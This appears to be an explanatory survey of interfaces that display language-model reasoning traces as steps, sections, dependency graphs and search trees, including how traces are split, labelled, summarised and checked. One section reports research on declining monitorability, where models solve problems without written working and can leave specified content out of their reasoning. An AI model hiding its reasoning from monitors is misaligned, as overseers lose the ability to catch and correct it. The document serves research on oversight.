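# Step-by-step, tree and graph displays of language model reasoning

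## Reasoning traces and why people struggle to check them

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate working before it gives its final answer. This working, called the reasoning trace, is prose, often mixed with formulas, in which the model restates the question, tries an approach, checks a result, and sometimes gives up and starts again. Researchers have built prototypes that turn traces into numbered steps, collapsible sections or diagrams so that people can follow the reasoning and catch mistakes. The main question is whether these prototypes help people find mistakes or mostly make them more satisfied and more confident that they have understood. Most of the evidence comes from user studies from 2025 and 2026.

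Step-by-step reasoning began as a prompting technique. Models solved harder problems when the prompt contained worked examples or asked them to think step by step. Developers then trained models to produce the steps unasked. The purpose was always to get better answers, and people only later began reading the steps as an explanation. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) argue in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* that people now use reasoning traces to judge whether to trust an answer, while researchers still mostly grade the traces on measures such as answer accuracy, which reveal little about whether a reader could spot an error.

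### Traces, displays and what readers want from them

Lim and colleagues also distinguish the trace from its display, the form in which a user sees it. One trace can have many displays, from plain text to a diagram, and a display can be good or bad independently of the reasoning in it.

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a diagnostic tool called ReasonDiag, gives a small example. Someone asks a model how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The trace gives the launch year as 1992, followed by "So we compute 2025-1992". Hubble was launched in 1990, so the answer is two years too low.

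There are four main ways to display a trace like this:

- Numbered steps are small units of the trace, listed in order, so that a reader can point to the exact line where 1992 first appears.
- Collapsible sections group neighbouring steps under a heading or summary, which the reader opens to see the text beneath.
- A dependency graph is a diagram in which an arrow runs from each premise to the step that relies on it, here from the launch year to the subtraction.
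- A search tree is a tree in which each branch is a different attempt at the problem, including attempts that the model abandoned.

The size of a step varies from system to system. It may be a sentence, a line or a longer passage.

Diagrams of models' final answers are a little older than diagrams of their reasoning traces. Two earlier research tools, Graphologue and Sensecape, turn the text of an answer into an interactive network that users can explore at several levels of detail. Argument mapping, which is older still, involves diagramming a conclusion with the reasons for it and the objections to it.

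People may open a trace for different reasons. Someone who wants to understand it needs to see how its steps connect, which in the Hubble case means seeing that the model recalls a year and then subtracts. Error detection is judging correctly whether the trace contains a fault. Error localization is naming the step where the fault occurs. This is harder than it sounds, even in the Hubble case, because the subtraction is correct given the year the model recalled. A reader who marks the subtraction as the mistake has detected the error but failed to locate it. A user may also want to steer the model, for instance by changing 1992 to 1990 and having it continue from there.

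A reader can understand a trace and still fail to find an error in it. Lim and colleagues measure understanding separately from detection and localization because, they note, a trace can be accurate and detailed while still making errors hard to find. For example, a display that makes the overall plan obvious might not help a reader find one wrong number.

### Length, and what readers find hard

The Hubble trace is unusually easy to check. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, its models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens (words or fragments of words) for a single request. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a visualization system of that name, cites a small open model that averages over 15,000 tokens on mathematical questions, which is longer than many academic papers.

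Traces can also be long when counted in steps. Chen and colleagues tested ReasonDiag's error checker on 13 traces of 28 to 154 statements each, five of which had more than 100. Lim and colleagues' experiment used traces that averaged fewer than four steps, so its results may not apply to traces of realistic length.

Felder and colleagues cite eye-tracking research in which readers coped with large volumes of text by skimming. Skimming a long reasoning trace can give readers the gist, but it is a poor way to find a single wrong premise among 150 sentences. Lim and colleagues cite earlier work on AI explanations, which found that users check an answer only when checking takes little enough effort.

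Two small studies asked people directly what they struggle with. Both were formative, meaning the researchers ran them to decide what to build.

Chen and colleagues ran an online survey of nine experienced users of reasoning models. The participants were 21 to 31 years old, and five did research in human-computer interaction, language processing or machine learning. Six said they sometimes look at reasoning traces, two said often and one said rarely. Each participant read an example trace that contained errors and tried to understand it, find the wrong steps and work out the root causes.

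Participants' most basic complaint was that the trace was too long and repetitive and lacked a summary. One said the model seemed to forget the logic it had used earlier. Self-corrections made the trace even harder to follow, because when a model doubles back, branches or revises an earlier claim, the order of the text stops matching the order of the argument. Four of the nine participants reported that they could not trace premises to conclusions, and one of those four also complained of abrupt jumps, where a step was not closely connected to anything before it.

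Participants also had no good way to check a step once they had found it. They searched the web or compared the claim with what they already knew. One asked for a tool that would review each step and flag possible errors. Participants differed on where to look first. One began with the model's plan, another went to the key assumptions and results, and a third watched for repetition as a sign that something was going wrong.

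Felder and colleagues worked with four experts, three machine learning researchers or engineers and one visualization researcher. Each expert explored traces as raw text and in three prototype displays, in varying order, completed a set of tasks, and was interviewed. Three complained about the mass of undifferentiated detail in the raw trace. Three stressed that they needed an unambiguous reading order, with the next step obvious at a glance. Three valued being able to tell the phases of the reasoning apart, and one wanted to see whether the model was repeating itself or trying an alternative. When a prototype allowed it, all four read the summaries first and opened the detail only where they wanted it.

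The two groups agree about length and the trouble with re-thinking but differ on structure. Chen's respondents wanted to connect premises to conclusions, which suggests a display with arrows. Felder's experts mostly wanted to read the steps in order. One liked the arrows in a prototype that showed the trace as a node-link diagram (boxes joined by lines), but the others preferred displays with a plain reading order, and the team dropped the diagram from its main study.

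A sample of thirteen people, most of them specialists, is not enough to show how common these difficulties are among ordinary users. The complaints are also self-reports, and someone who says that a trace was tiring to read may still have found the error in it. The two studies are still useful as a list of candidate problems, because the problems call for different remedies. Summaries and collapsible sections could help with length, a dependency graph with lost premises, and a search tree with abandoned attempts. But a reader checking when Hubble was launched needs outside information, however the text is arranged. ReasonDiag therefore combines its diagrams with an automatic checker that searches the web for evidence and tests the logic of each step. This makes such a system harder to test, since a user who finds the faulty step may have been helped by the diagram or by the checker's warning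 flag.

### How much of the trace products show

Most people who use a commercial reasoning model never see its full trace. In March 2026, Chen and colleagues surveyed the chat product and the API of each of seven providers. An API is the interface developers use to connect their own software to a model. The table gives the survey's results, except for the OpenAI and Anthropic API entries, which follow those companies' more recent documentation.

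| Provider | Chat product | API |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Summary | Summary as an option; no raw trace |
| Google | Summary | Summary |
| Anthropic | Summary | Summary, off by default on the newest models; no raw trace |
| xAI | Summary | Nothing |
| DeepSeek | Full trace | Full trace |
| Qwen | Full trace | Full trace |
| Mistral | Full trace | Full trace |

The Anthropic entry differs from the one in the survey, which listed the company's API as returning raw reasoning. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, no setting returns the raw trace. Developers can get a summary, written by a different model from the one that did the reasoning. On recent models, the summary is hidden unless the developer asks for it. Several of these models may refuse if a user asks them to put their internal reasoning in the answer. Anthropic gives preventing misuse as a reason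 for showing summaries.

Similarly, OpenAI charges for reasoning tokens and reports how many each request used, but its API does not return their text. Developers can request a summary. Vercel, a cloud company that passes requests on to OpenAI's models, also documents this option.

This limits the research, because a display can link every summary back to the model's own words only if those words are available, and four of the seven providers do not show them in their chat products. Felder and colleagues built their prototypes around the structure of traces from DeepSeek-R1, whose full trace is available. Chen and colleagues say that ReasonDiag can also work on summaries if they contain dozens of steps or come with explanations, though with less detail. The software probably can do this, but a person who checks a summary is checking a second model's account of the reasoning, which may leave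 out the faulty step.

### The gap between written reasoning and computation

Even a complete trace may not record the computation that produced the answer, and no display can fix this. A model can do part of the work internally without writing it down, and it can write steps that had little influence on the result. Lim and colleagues cite research from 2023 showing that written explanations can be unfaithful to the factors that determined a model's prediction, so they do not treat traces as faithful records. Felder and colleagues also do not claim that a trace matches the model's underlying processes.

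A reasoning trace may not show how the model reached its answer, and how much this matters depends on the reader's purpose. Someone reading a proof can check whether each line follows from the ones before it, and a valid proof is valid however the model arrived at it. But someone who wants to know why a model recommended one job applicant over another may not find the real reason in the trace, even if the trace contains no errors.

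Reasoning traces appear to be getting harder to check. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests new models before their release, published the post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. It reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. A system is monitorable to the extent that a monitor, often another AI model, can catch it doing something undesirable by reading its reasoning or actions. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected. They are mainly concerned with automated monitors, but a person looking at a display depends on the same text.

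One of the institute's tests measured how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing any working. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, says OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a student who is strong at competition mathematics about 40 minutes. The previous best among tested models was about 6 minutes. Both figures are uncertain estimates of difficulty. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum analysis that used a broader set of tasks, puts the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes, and possibly anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. It cites 30 minutes as AISI's figure for mathematics. The same analysts had earlier expected models to reach 30 minutes only by the end of the decade.

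This means that a trace may be missing steps. If a model can do half an hour of a good student's mathematics internally, it doesn't need to write down the intermediate results that a human reader would want to check. The abrupt jumps that bothered one of Chen's participants could become more common, and a dependency graph cannot include an arrow from a premise that the model never wrote.

AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over traces of tens of thousands of words. These tests used explicit instructions, and AISI has no figures on how often anything similar happens in ordinary use.

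Developers report the same trend. In the model card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI acknowledges a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes part of the decline to training on text prediction, because models that predict text better also reason better without written steps. The researchers used proxies they call imperfect, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they grow more intelligent.

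AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where a model would need long reasoning to misbehave. It sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

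## Cutting a trace into steps and collapsible sections

Software that turns a trace into numbered steps or collapsible sections usually works in five stages. It splits the text, labels each piece, groups neighbouring pieces into sections, summarises each section, and keeps a link back to the original text.

ReTrace, the system that Felder and colleagues built, uses a short program to cut a trace from DeepSeek-R1 at every line break and number the pieces. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, takes the numbered text and returns groups of step numbers, each with a label and a summary. The program then uses the numbers to put the original text back under the summaries.

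Each stage can go wrong, as the following example shows. A model has to work out the area in square feet of a bathroom floor that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses this question to illustrate its displays, but the reasoning below is made up.

1. The width is 10 × 6 = 60 inches.
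2. That is 60 / 12 = 5 feet.
3. The length is 20 × 6 = 120 inches.
4. That is 120 / 12 = 12 feet.
5. So the area is 5 × 12 = 60 square feet.
6. Alternatively, there are 10 × 20 = 200 tiles.
7. Each tile covers 0.25 square feet, so the area is 200 × 0.25 = 50 square feet.
8. The first way is more direct, so the answer is 60.

Step 4 is wrong because 120 / 12 is 10. Step 5 multiplies correctly, but its result is wrong because it uses the result of step 4. The model finds the correct floor area, 50 square feet, in step 7 and discards it in step 8.

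### Where to cut

Researchers have no agreed definition of a step, as *TRACES* (2026) notes in a survey of splitting methods. *StepWiser* (2025) has one of the clearer definitions, though most display systems use something cruder. Under its rules for the model that splits the trace, each step should serve a single purpose and follow one unbroken line of logic, and a new step should begin when the work enters a new phase, such as moving from solving to checking.

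The choice of rule matters a good deal even for the tile trace. Cutting at the end of every sentence gives the eight steps above, so a reader can point to the fault in step 4. Cutting only at cue words such as "wait" and "alternatively" gives two pieces, steps 1 to 5 and steps 6 to 8, so a reader can only narrow the fault down to the five calculations in the first piece. But the two pieces make it obvious that the model tried two methods, which is easy to miss in a list of eight lines.

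Cutting a trace at line breaks takes little computation and uses divisions already in the text. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes cutting at blank lines as the common default but notes that researchers have done little to validate it. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) reports one check, in which three language models voted on whether the meaning changed at 200 blank lines sampled from each of two collections of traces. It changed at 33.5% of the blank lines in one collection and 28.0% in the other. Between the start and end of a single step, it changed in only 2.5% and 1.0% of cases.

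So a piece between two blank lines rarely mixes two ideas, but around 70% of the cuts fall where the same idea continues. These extra cuts make the list long, though they can be useful, since a reader may well want two successive calculations on separate lines. ReTrace cuts at single line breaks, which can only produce more pieces.

*Reasoning Jury* (2026) points out that the rule is also less reliable when the model that wrote the trace uses few line breaks. The system in that paper cuts at a blank line only if the text before it ends like a sentence, which helps keep code and multi-line algebra in one piece.

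**Sentences.** In ReasonDiag, Chen and colleagues treat every sentence as a step. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) argue for this choice in *Thought Anchors*, a study of which parts of a trace most influence the rest. They say paragraphs are more likely to combine several reasoning steps, while single tokens are less coherent as units.

Splitting a trace into sentences produces many steps. The traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences. The 13 traces on which Chen and colleagues tested their error checker had 2,030 sentences in total, of which only 1,171 made a checkable claim. The rest were remarks such as "Let us consider this approach". Chen and colleagues acknowledge that giving every simple operation its own mark clutters the overview, and they plan to merge simple operations in a later version.

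*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares cutting traces at blank lines with cutting them at sentences. When the researchers cut at blank lines, 82.2% of the pieces had exactly one function, such as planning or deducing. On a sample of 100 traces, cutting at sentences produced about 1.63 times as many pieces without changing the main patterns in the data. The researchers chose paragraphs, but their aim was to describe how models reason. Someone who has to identify one faulty line may prefer sentences.

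Even a single sentence can be too long to treat as one step. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for mapping the structure of traces, splits "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" in two because the first half states a result and the second half announces a check. Under this scheme, traces from one model on competition mathematics averaged 456 pieces.

**Cue words.** ReasoningLens, an open-source tool that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *REASONINGLENS*, cuts a trace at words that tend to signal a change of plan, such as "but", "wait" and "alternatively". Cuts made this way can agree closely with a language model's. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compares a cue-word program's cuts with GPT-5 Mini's on 545 traces of science questions. Of the program's pieces,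 91.5% matched GPT-5 Mini's, 8.4% were too coarse and fewer than 0.1% were too fine. In about a fifth of the traces, more than 5% of the pieces were wrong.

Those traces all came from one small model, and the researchers compiled the word list for that model, so it may not suit others. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports that reasoning models, especially smaller ones, often use "But" as filler, and the researchers dropped "Hmm" from their list for similar reasons. A change of plan can also come without a cue. If step 6 of the tile trace began "There are also 200 tiles", the rule would return the whole trace as one piece.

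Hippo, the prototype in *Interactive Reasoning* by Pang, Li and colleagues (2025), arranges a trace as a tree of topics, with each passage under the broader subject it belongs to. A second model, GPT-4o, inserts markers where each topic or subtopic begins and ends. The team did not split the trace by paragraph because several paragraphs may discuss the same topic. They gave GPT-4o the text in small chunks because models do worse on long inputs.

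Topics work well for the questions Hippo's users asked, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating their food. They work less well for the tile trace, where "Length of the floor" is a reasonable topic but the error is in one division within it.

According to *Reasoning Jury*, a model asked to mark up a long trace may cut it differently on each run and may change the wording. Changed wording is the more serious risk for anyone looking for mistakes, since a model copying out "120 / 12 = 12" might correct it to "120 / 12 = 10". Hippo's method is in principle open to this risk because it involves marking up the text itself. ReTrace avoids it because its second model returns only step numbers, labels and summaries.

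**Tags for facts, formulas and calculations.** Zhou and colleagues break the text down most thoroughly. One of their displays, interactive chain-of-thought (iCoT), shows a solution one step at a time with the important numbers in colour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet first converts the problem and its solution into a tagged version that separates the given facts, the steps in words, the formulas, the calculations and the variables. A model then combines the tagged content with a fixed template to produce the display.

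In the tile trace, "120 / 12 = 12" would get its own calculation tag, and a reader could check it without reading the rest. This kind of tagging only works for material that divides neatly into steps. Zhou and colleagues used it on school mathematics problems with solutions of four to seven steps. They also knew in advance where the errors were, and used a separate tag to keep the wrong step in the same place in every display. A tool for checking new traces would not have that tag, because the errors would not yet be known.

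### Labelling schemes

Labels let a reader find the plan, the calculations or the places where the model reconsiders without reading the whole trace. Labeling schemes differ mainly in whether a label describes a stage of the whole trace or the role of one sentence.

ReTrace divides a trace into four phases, which Felder and colleagues adapted from a study of DeepSeek-R1 by Marjanović and colleagues:

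- In problem definition, the model restates the task and says what it has to find.
- In the initial solution, it breaks the problem down, works through it and reaches a first answer.
- In refinement and verification, which is optional, it pauses, re-checks, corrects itself, tries alternatives or abandons a line of work.
- In the final answer, it expresses its confidence and prepares the output.

Each phase has named subphases, twelve in all. Felder and colleagues call the scheme validated, citing human annotation in the original study. In a comparison of such schemes, Lee and colleagues list it as not verified by multiple annotators. Both may be right, since one annotator can check labels without a second repeating the work.

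*Thought Anchors* has eight labels for single sentences, and ReasonDiag uses the same eight. They are problem setup, plan generation, fact retrieval, active computation, uncertainty management (which includes backtracking), result consolidation, self-checking and final answer. Bogdan and colleagues had GPT-4o label the sentences in 20 traces of difficult mathematics problems. Active computation made up 32.7% of sentences, fact retrieval 20.1%, plan generation 15.5%, uncertainty management 14.0% and final answer 0.7%.

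ReasoningLens separates strategy (breaking a problem down, backtracking and validating a result) from execution (recalling knowledge, carrying out a procedure and stating an intermediate finding). It shows strategy as a small number of upper-level sections, with the execution inside each one. The section types include "reasoning step", "intermediate answer" and "check".

Here is how the three schemes might label the tile trace, if they were applied sensibly:

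| Steps | ReTrace | *Thought Anchors* | ReasoningLens, upper level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Initial solution | Active computation | Reasoning step |
| 5 | Initial solution (first answer) | Active computation | Intermediate answer |
| 6–7 | Refinement (try alternative) | Active computation | Check |
| 8 | Final answer | Final answer | Final answer |

The labels describe what a step is for, so the incorrect division in step 4 gets the same label as the three correct steps before it. The labels might even lead a reader away from the error. Someone who looks first at the passages marked as uncertain would skip step 4, as well as the wrong launch year in the Hubble trace, which counts as fact retrieval. In ReasoningLens, an arithmetic error belongs to execution, the level that a reader opens last.

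A wrong label can do more harm than an uninformative one. Felder and colleagues publish a sample of ReTrace's output in which a model calculates how much more money a girl needs for a wallet, arrives at $5, and then checks the calculation. ReTrace labels the check "Correction", which its scheme reserves for fixing an assumption or a calculation. Nothing needed fixing, and the scheme has another label, "Re-examine", for checks that make no progress. If steps 6 and 7 of the tile trace had the label "Correction", a reader could reasonably assume that the model had corrected its mistake.

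Models agree with people fairly well on common labels and less well on rare ones. Chen, Wu and colleagues sorted steps into 17 categories and compared a model's labels with experts' labels using Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.811 over all steps but only 0.594 when every category counted equally. Causal attribution, in which the model works out why something went wrong, was among the weak categories, although someone looking for errors would probably want to find those steps.

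### Grouping the pieces, and how often the result is right

Most of these systems use a model to group the pieces. In ReTrace and ReasoningLens, a section can contain only consecutive steps. ReasonDiag's sections can be nested, and Hippo's topics can branch repeatedly. Keeping steps in order makes a section easy to check against the original but can separate parts that a reader needs to compare. In the tile trace, the two rival answers, 60 and 50, end up in different sections.

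The most direct test of automatic grouping is LensBench, a set of 130 traces that Zhang and colleagues assembled to evaluate ReasoningLens. Each trace has a reference structure that lists its sections, their types and the connections between them. Five models structured every trace. The best, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, got 79.5% of section types right, and the worst, Gemma-4-26B, got 70.9%. A second score, for how closely the whole diagram resembled the reference, ranged from 68.0% to 72.3%.

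Both scores are more lenient than they look. The score for section types counts only sections that the system placed in roughly the right part of the trace. The researchers divide the number of text units shared by the system's section and the reference section by the number that at least one of them covers, and require a result of at least 0.5. If a reference section covers steps 1 to 5 of the tile trace, a system's section covering steps 1 to 3 would pass, at 3/5, and its label would be scored, while one covering only steps 1 and 2 would fail, at 2/5, and its label would be left out of the score.

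For the similarity score, the researchers count the smallest number of edits *d* that would turn one diagram into the other, where an edit adds, removes or relabels a section or a connection. They then compute

similarity = 1 − *d* / *Z*

where *Z* is the number of sections and connections in both diagrams together. Because *Z* counts both diagrams, one with the right shape and every label wrong would still score at least 50%. If two diagrams are the same size and score 70%, turning one into the other takes six edits for every ten elements in it.

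GPT-5.4 wrote the reference structures, and people then reviewed them and threw out traces with implausible structures or unsupported connections. The reviewers had to decide whether each label was defensible, which is easier than choosing a label unprompted. The scores therefore measure agreement with GPT-5.4 on traces where its answer looked reasonable to a person.

In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee and colleagues first had people label 31 traces from scratch, and the best model reached an F1 score of 0.865 against those labels. (F1 accounts for both missed and wrong labels, and 1 is perfect.) The researchers also corrected a model's labels on 30 other traces, and the model scored 0.909 against the corrected versions. The gap between the two scores was much larger for the links between steps. The comparison isn't clean because the traces were different, but the results fit the suspicion that people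 who edit a model's work leave much of it unchanged.

The people who labelled from scratch agreed closely with one another, scoring 0.885 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. But they all worked from cuts that one of the researchers had already made. Their agreement is evidence that the labels are clear, but it doesn't show whether two people would cut a trace in the same places.

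One scheme for dividing traces may work on many models. Lee and colleagues found that traces from different reasoning models have very similar structures, much more similar than those from the ordinary models they compared. The phrases that signal a change of plan seem to vary more between models than the structure does.

Even a correct structure can be too coarse for finding errors. One LensBench trace, about the chance that three random points on a circle form an acute triangle, has 32 numbered passages, and a single section of the reference structure covers 18 of them. If a checker reports only that the error is in that section, the next reader still has to search 18 passages.

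### Summaries and links to the original text

ReTrace writes a one-sentence summary of each phase and each subphase. ReasonDiag does the same for its sections. Hippo shows a summary when the user collapses a branch of the tree. Pang and colleagues report that only three of Hippo's 16 study participants collapsed a branch, and that they did so after the full tree had appeared.

Felder's experts went to the summaries first, and that is where a fault can most easily disappear. Consider three summaries of the tile trace:

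- "The model converts both sides to feet and multiplies them to get 60 square feet." This is an accurate account of steps 1 to 5. It leaves out the line with the mistake, and reads as though everything went well.
- "The model finds that the floor is 5 feet by 10 feet." Here the summarizing model has done the division correctly and repaired the trace without saying so. A reader who checks the summary will find nothing wrong with it.
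- "The model works out the area in two ways and chooses the more direct one." This omits the fact that the two ways gave different answers, which is the best clue in the whole trace.

Models do make reasoning sound more certain when they summarize it. In the wallet example, the trace ends with "I think $5 is correct." ReTrace's summary describes the model as "confidently stating" the answer, and another summary describes it as having "rigorously verified" the result. The answer was right, but the same wording over a wrong answer would give readers a reason to stop checking. Descriptions of rigorous checking would also often be undeserved, since Chen, Wu and colleagues found that most of the double-checking models do after reaching an answer is shallow and rarely changes anything.

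LensBench scores the types and arrangement of sections but not the wording of summaries, so it doesn't help here. The closest evidence comes from summaries of ordinary documents. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), human summaries won 68% of comparisons with those of five models on faithfulness to the source. The human win rate fell to 65% when the models listed the main claims before writing, and to 64% when they revised their drafts. The paper suggests that revision tends to remove content the model is uncertain about. That may be sensible for a news article, but doubtful passages are among the first that someone checking a reasoning trace should see.

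*RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks* (2026) includes a prompt that condenses a trace to at most seven steps and tells the model to remove failed or irrelevant attempts. Removing them makes sense there because the condensed trace is meant to be a tidy worked example for other models. A display that used the same prompt could delete steps 6 and 7 of the tile trace, which contain the correct answer, because the model rejected that attempt.

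The usual safeguard is a link from each summary to the text it covers. ReTrace uses step numbers to restore the exact words. In ReasonDiag, selecting a section scrolls a panel with the full trace to the matching passage and highlights it. A reader who follows these links can catch an error that the summary hides. But ReTrace shows only the phase summaries at first, and reaching the original text takes two more clicks, one for the phase and one for the subphase. Someone who has just read that the model converted both sides to feet and multiplied them has little reason to click further. A summary that kept the intermediate values, 5 feet by 12 feet, would at least show the wrong number on the first screen.

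## Linking steps into dependency graphs and search trees

Once software has cut a trace into steps, it can draw lines between them. Researchers call almost any result a tree or a graph, but the lines can mean quite different things. Hippo, ReasonDiag and ReasoningLens each draw a different structure. *ReasonGraph* (Li, Shareghi and Collier, 2025) presents a web tool that draws search trees, and *GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents one that draws argument maps.

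| Structure | What a line means | Question it answers | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic hierarchy | This passage belongs under that subject | What does the trace discuss? | Hippo |
| Dependency graph | This step relies on that one | What does this claim rest on? | ReasonDiag |
| Search tree | The model made this attempt from that point | What did the model try and abandon? | ReasonGraph, ReasoningLens |
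| Argument map | This reason supports or opposes that claim | What are the reasons for and against the conclusion? | Graphionale |

The tile trace, in which a wrong conversion leads the model to answer 60 square feet instead of 50, would look different in each.

In a topic hierarchy, the width and the length might sit under "Measurements" and the area under "Result". No line would connect the wrong length to the wrong area, because they belong to different topics. Hippo, Pang and colleagues' system, does have one link that cuts across topics. When a user hovers over a sentence of the final response, Hippo highlights the related passages in the tree.

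A search tree of the same trace would have two branches, one for converting the sides to feet and one for counting tiles. ReasonGraph produces its trees by prompting the model to solve the problem with a named search method, such as beam search, and to score each step from 0 to 1 for how promising it is. The tool adds the scores along each path and highlights the path with the highest total. In one example, about moving from journalism to book editing, a path through freelance work scores 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.8 and a path through formal training scores 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.8 = 2.2. These scores are the model's own estimates, so a high total is not evidence that a path is correct. In the abstract of the July 2025 version, Li and colleagues say the tool improves error identification, but the evaluation they mention there covers parsing, speed and usability.

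Building a tree is harder in ReasoningLens, because the tree has to be recovered from a trace that the model wrote as continuous prose. Zhang and colleagues use a language model to join large sections of the trace with links for forward reasoning, backtracking and detached verification (a check separate from the main line of work).

An argument map would put "The area is 60 square feet" at the top, with the multiplication as a reason for it and the tile count as an objection. Of the four structures, only this one has a standard way to show that 50 contradicts 60. But Graphionale has GPT-5.4 build the map from a question and an answer, not from the trace, and then derives a diagram and a text version from that map. The tile count would appear only if GPT-5.4 generated it again. Wang and colleagues also warn that a graph may make flawed reasoning look more credible than it is.

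### How software finds the premises

A dependency graph shows most directly how one wrong step leads to another, but only if its arrows are right. ReasonDiag finds them with a method called PARC, short for premise-augmented reasoning chains. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, define the premises of a step as the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. Let F(*s* | *P*) be 1 if a checker can verify step *s* from the set *P*, and 0 if it cannot. Then *P* has to meet two conditions:

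F(*s* | *P*) = 1

F(*s* | *P* without *p*) = 0, for every *p* in *P*

The premises of "5 × 12 = 60 square feet" are the steps that give the width as 5 feet and the length as 12 feet. If either step were missing, a checker could not tell where one of the numbers came from. The step that gives the length as 120 inches is not a premise, because the multiplication depends on it only indirectly.

In practice, the software gives a language model the question, the solution so far and the next step, and asks which earlier steps the next one directly relies on. It repeats this for every step instead of computing F. Arrows run only from earlier steps to later ones. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) points out that a loop would mean some step depended on text that had not yet been written.

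Mukherjee and colleagues also tried asking the model about every pair of steps separately. A trace of 154 steps then needs 11,781 requests, compared with 154 for the standard method, which makes one request per step. The pairwise method was also less accurate overall, because the model tended to mark indirect dependencies as direct ones.

Links can be judged by recall, the share of true links that the software finds, and precision, the share of the links it draws that are true. GPT-4o had 94% recall and 86% precision on grade-school problems, and 90% recall and 69% precision on competition problems. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, had about 97% recall on both. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, found only 60% to 73% of the true links, depending on the problem set.

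Another model, o1-preview, supplied the links that this test treated as correct. Two of the researchers checked 71 of its annotations and disagreed with four, usually because o1-preview had listed too many premises. The solutions were step-by-step answers from a small model, without the long detours common in reasoning traces.

Mukherjee and colleagues consider recall more important than precision when identifying a step's premises, because a checker can still verify a step if given an extra premise, but not if one is missing. This makes sense for an automatic checker, but a person reading a diagram also needs precision, since an extra arrow from a faulty step makes a sound step look suspect.

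A recall of 90% still leaves a lot of incomplete graphs. Five arrows connect the steps behind the answer to the tile problem. If the software finds each with probability 0.9, and misses are independent, the chance that it finds all five is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

For ten arrows the chance is 0.35, and for twenty it is 0.12. Misses are probably not independent. A model is more likely to miss a premise that the text leaves unstated, so the gaps may cluster in some traces. Many steps also have more than one path to the answer, so a single gap does not disconnect them from it.

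Long traces have many more than twenty links. In Lee and colleagues' collection of 1,260 annotated traces, steps have 1.3 to 2.0 incoming links on average. At that rate, a competition-mathematics trace of 456 steps would have roughly 600 to 900 links, and a method with 90% recall would miss 60 to 90 of them.

Performance on such traces may well be lower. On the 31 traces that people labelled from scratch, the best model's links reached an F1 score of only 0.646, although the people agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.92). The task was harder than PARC's because the model also had to choose among 14 types of link. Chen and colleagues cite PARC's 90% recall as a reason for using the method in ReasonDiag, but their own evaluation tested the error flags, not the links.

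A display could show which links are doubtful by drawing weak ones as faint lines, based on a model's ratings. The prompt in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) has the model give each direct dependency a confidence between 0 and 1 and leave out any below 0.3. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* has a model rate the strength of each link from 0 to 10 and label its type, such as inference, background or repetition. These ratings may be wrong, and the display would still lack any link the model missed.

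### How one fault spreads

The ancestors of a step are all the steps it relies on, directly or through other steps. Its descendants are all the steps that rely on it. Here is the full dependency graph of the tile trace, written as a table:

| Step | Content | Relies on | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Width: 10 × 6 = 60 inches | Question | Sound |
| 2 | 60 / 12 = 5 feet | 1 | Sound |
| 3 | Length: 20 × 6 = 120 inches | Question | Sound |
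| 4 | 120 / 12 = 12 feet | 3 | Faulty |
| 5 | 5 × 12 = 60 square feet | 2 and 4 | Tainted |
| 6 | 10 × 20 = 200 tiles | Question | Sound |
| 7 | 200 × 0.25 = 50 square feet | 6 and question | Sound |
| 8 | The answer is 60 | 5 | Tainted |

Steps 5 and 8 are the descendants of step 4. Mukherjee and colleagues would call the fault in step 4 a native error and those in steps 5 and 8 accumulation errors, because each of those steps is valid in itself but has at least one incorrect premise. A reader who traces the wrong answer back through its ancestors will reach step 4 and can stop there, since steps 1 to 3 are sound.

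PARC similarly uses the graph to help an automatic checker. The checker looks for arithmetic mistakes in each step alone, then checks the step's logic using only its premises. Finally, the program follows the graph's arrows and marks any otherwise correct step that has an incorrect premise.

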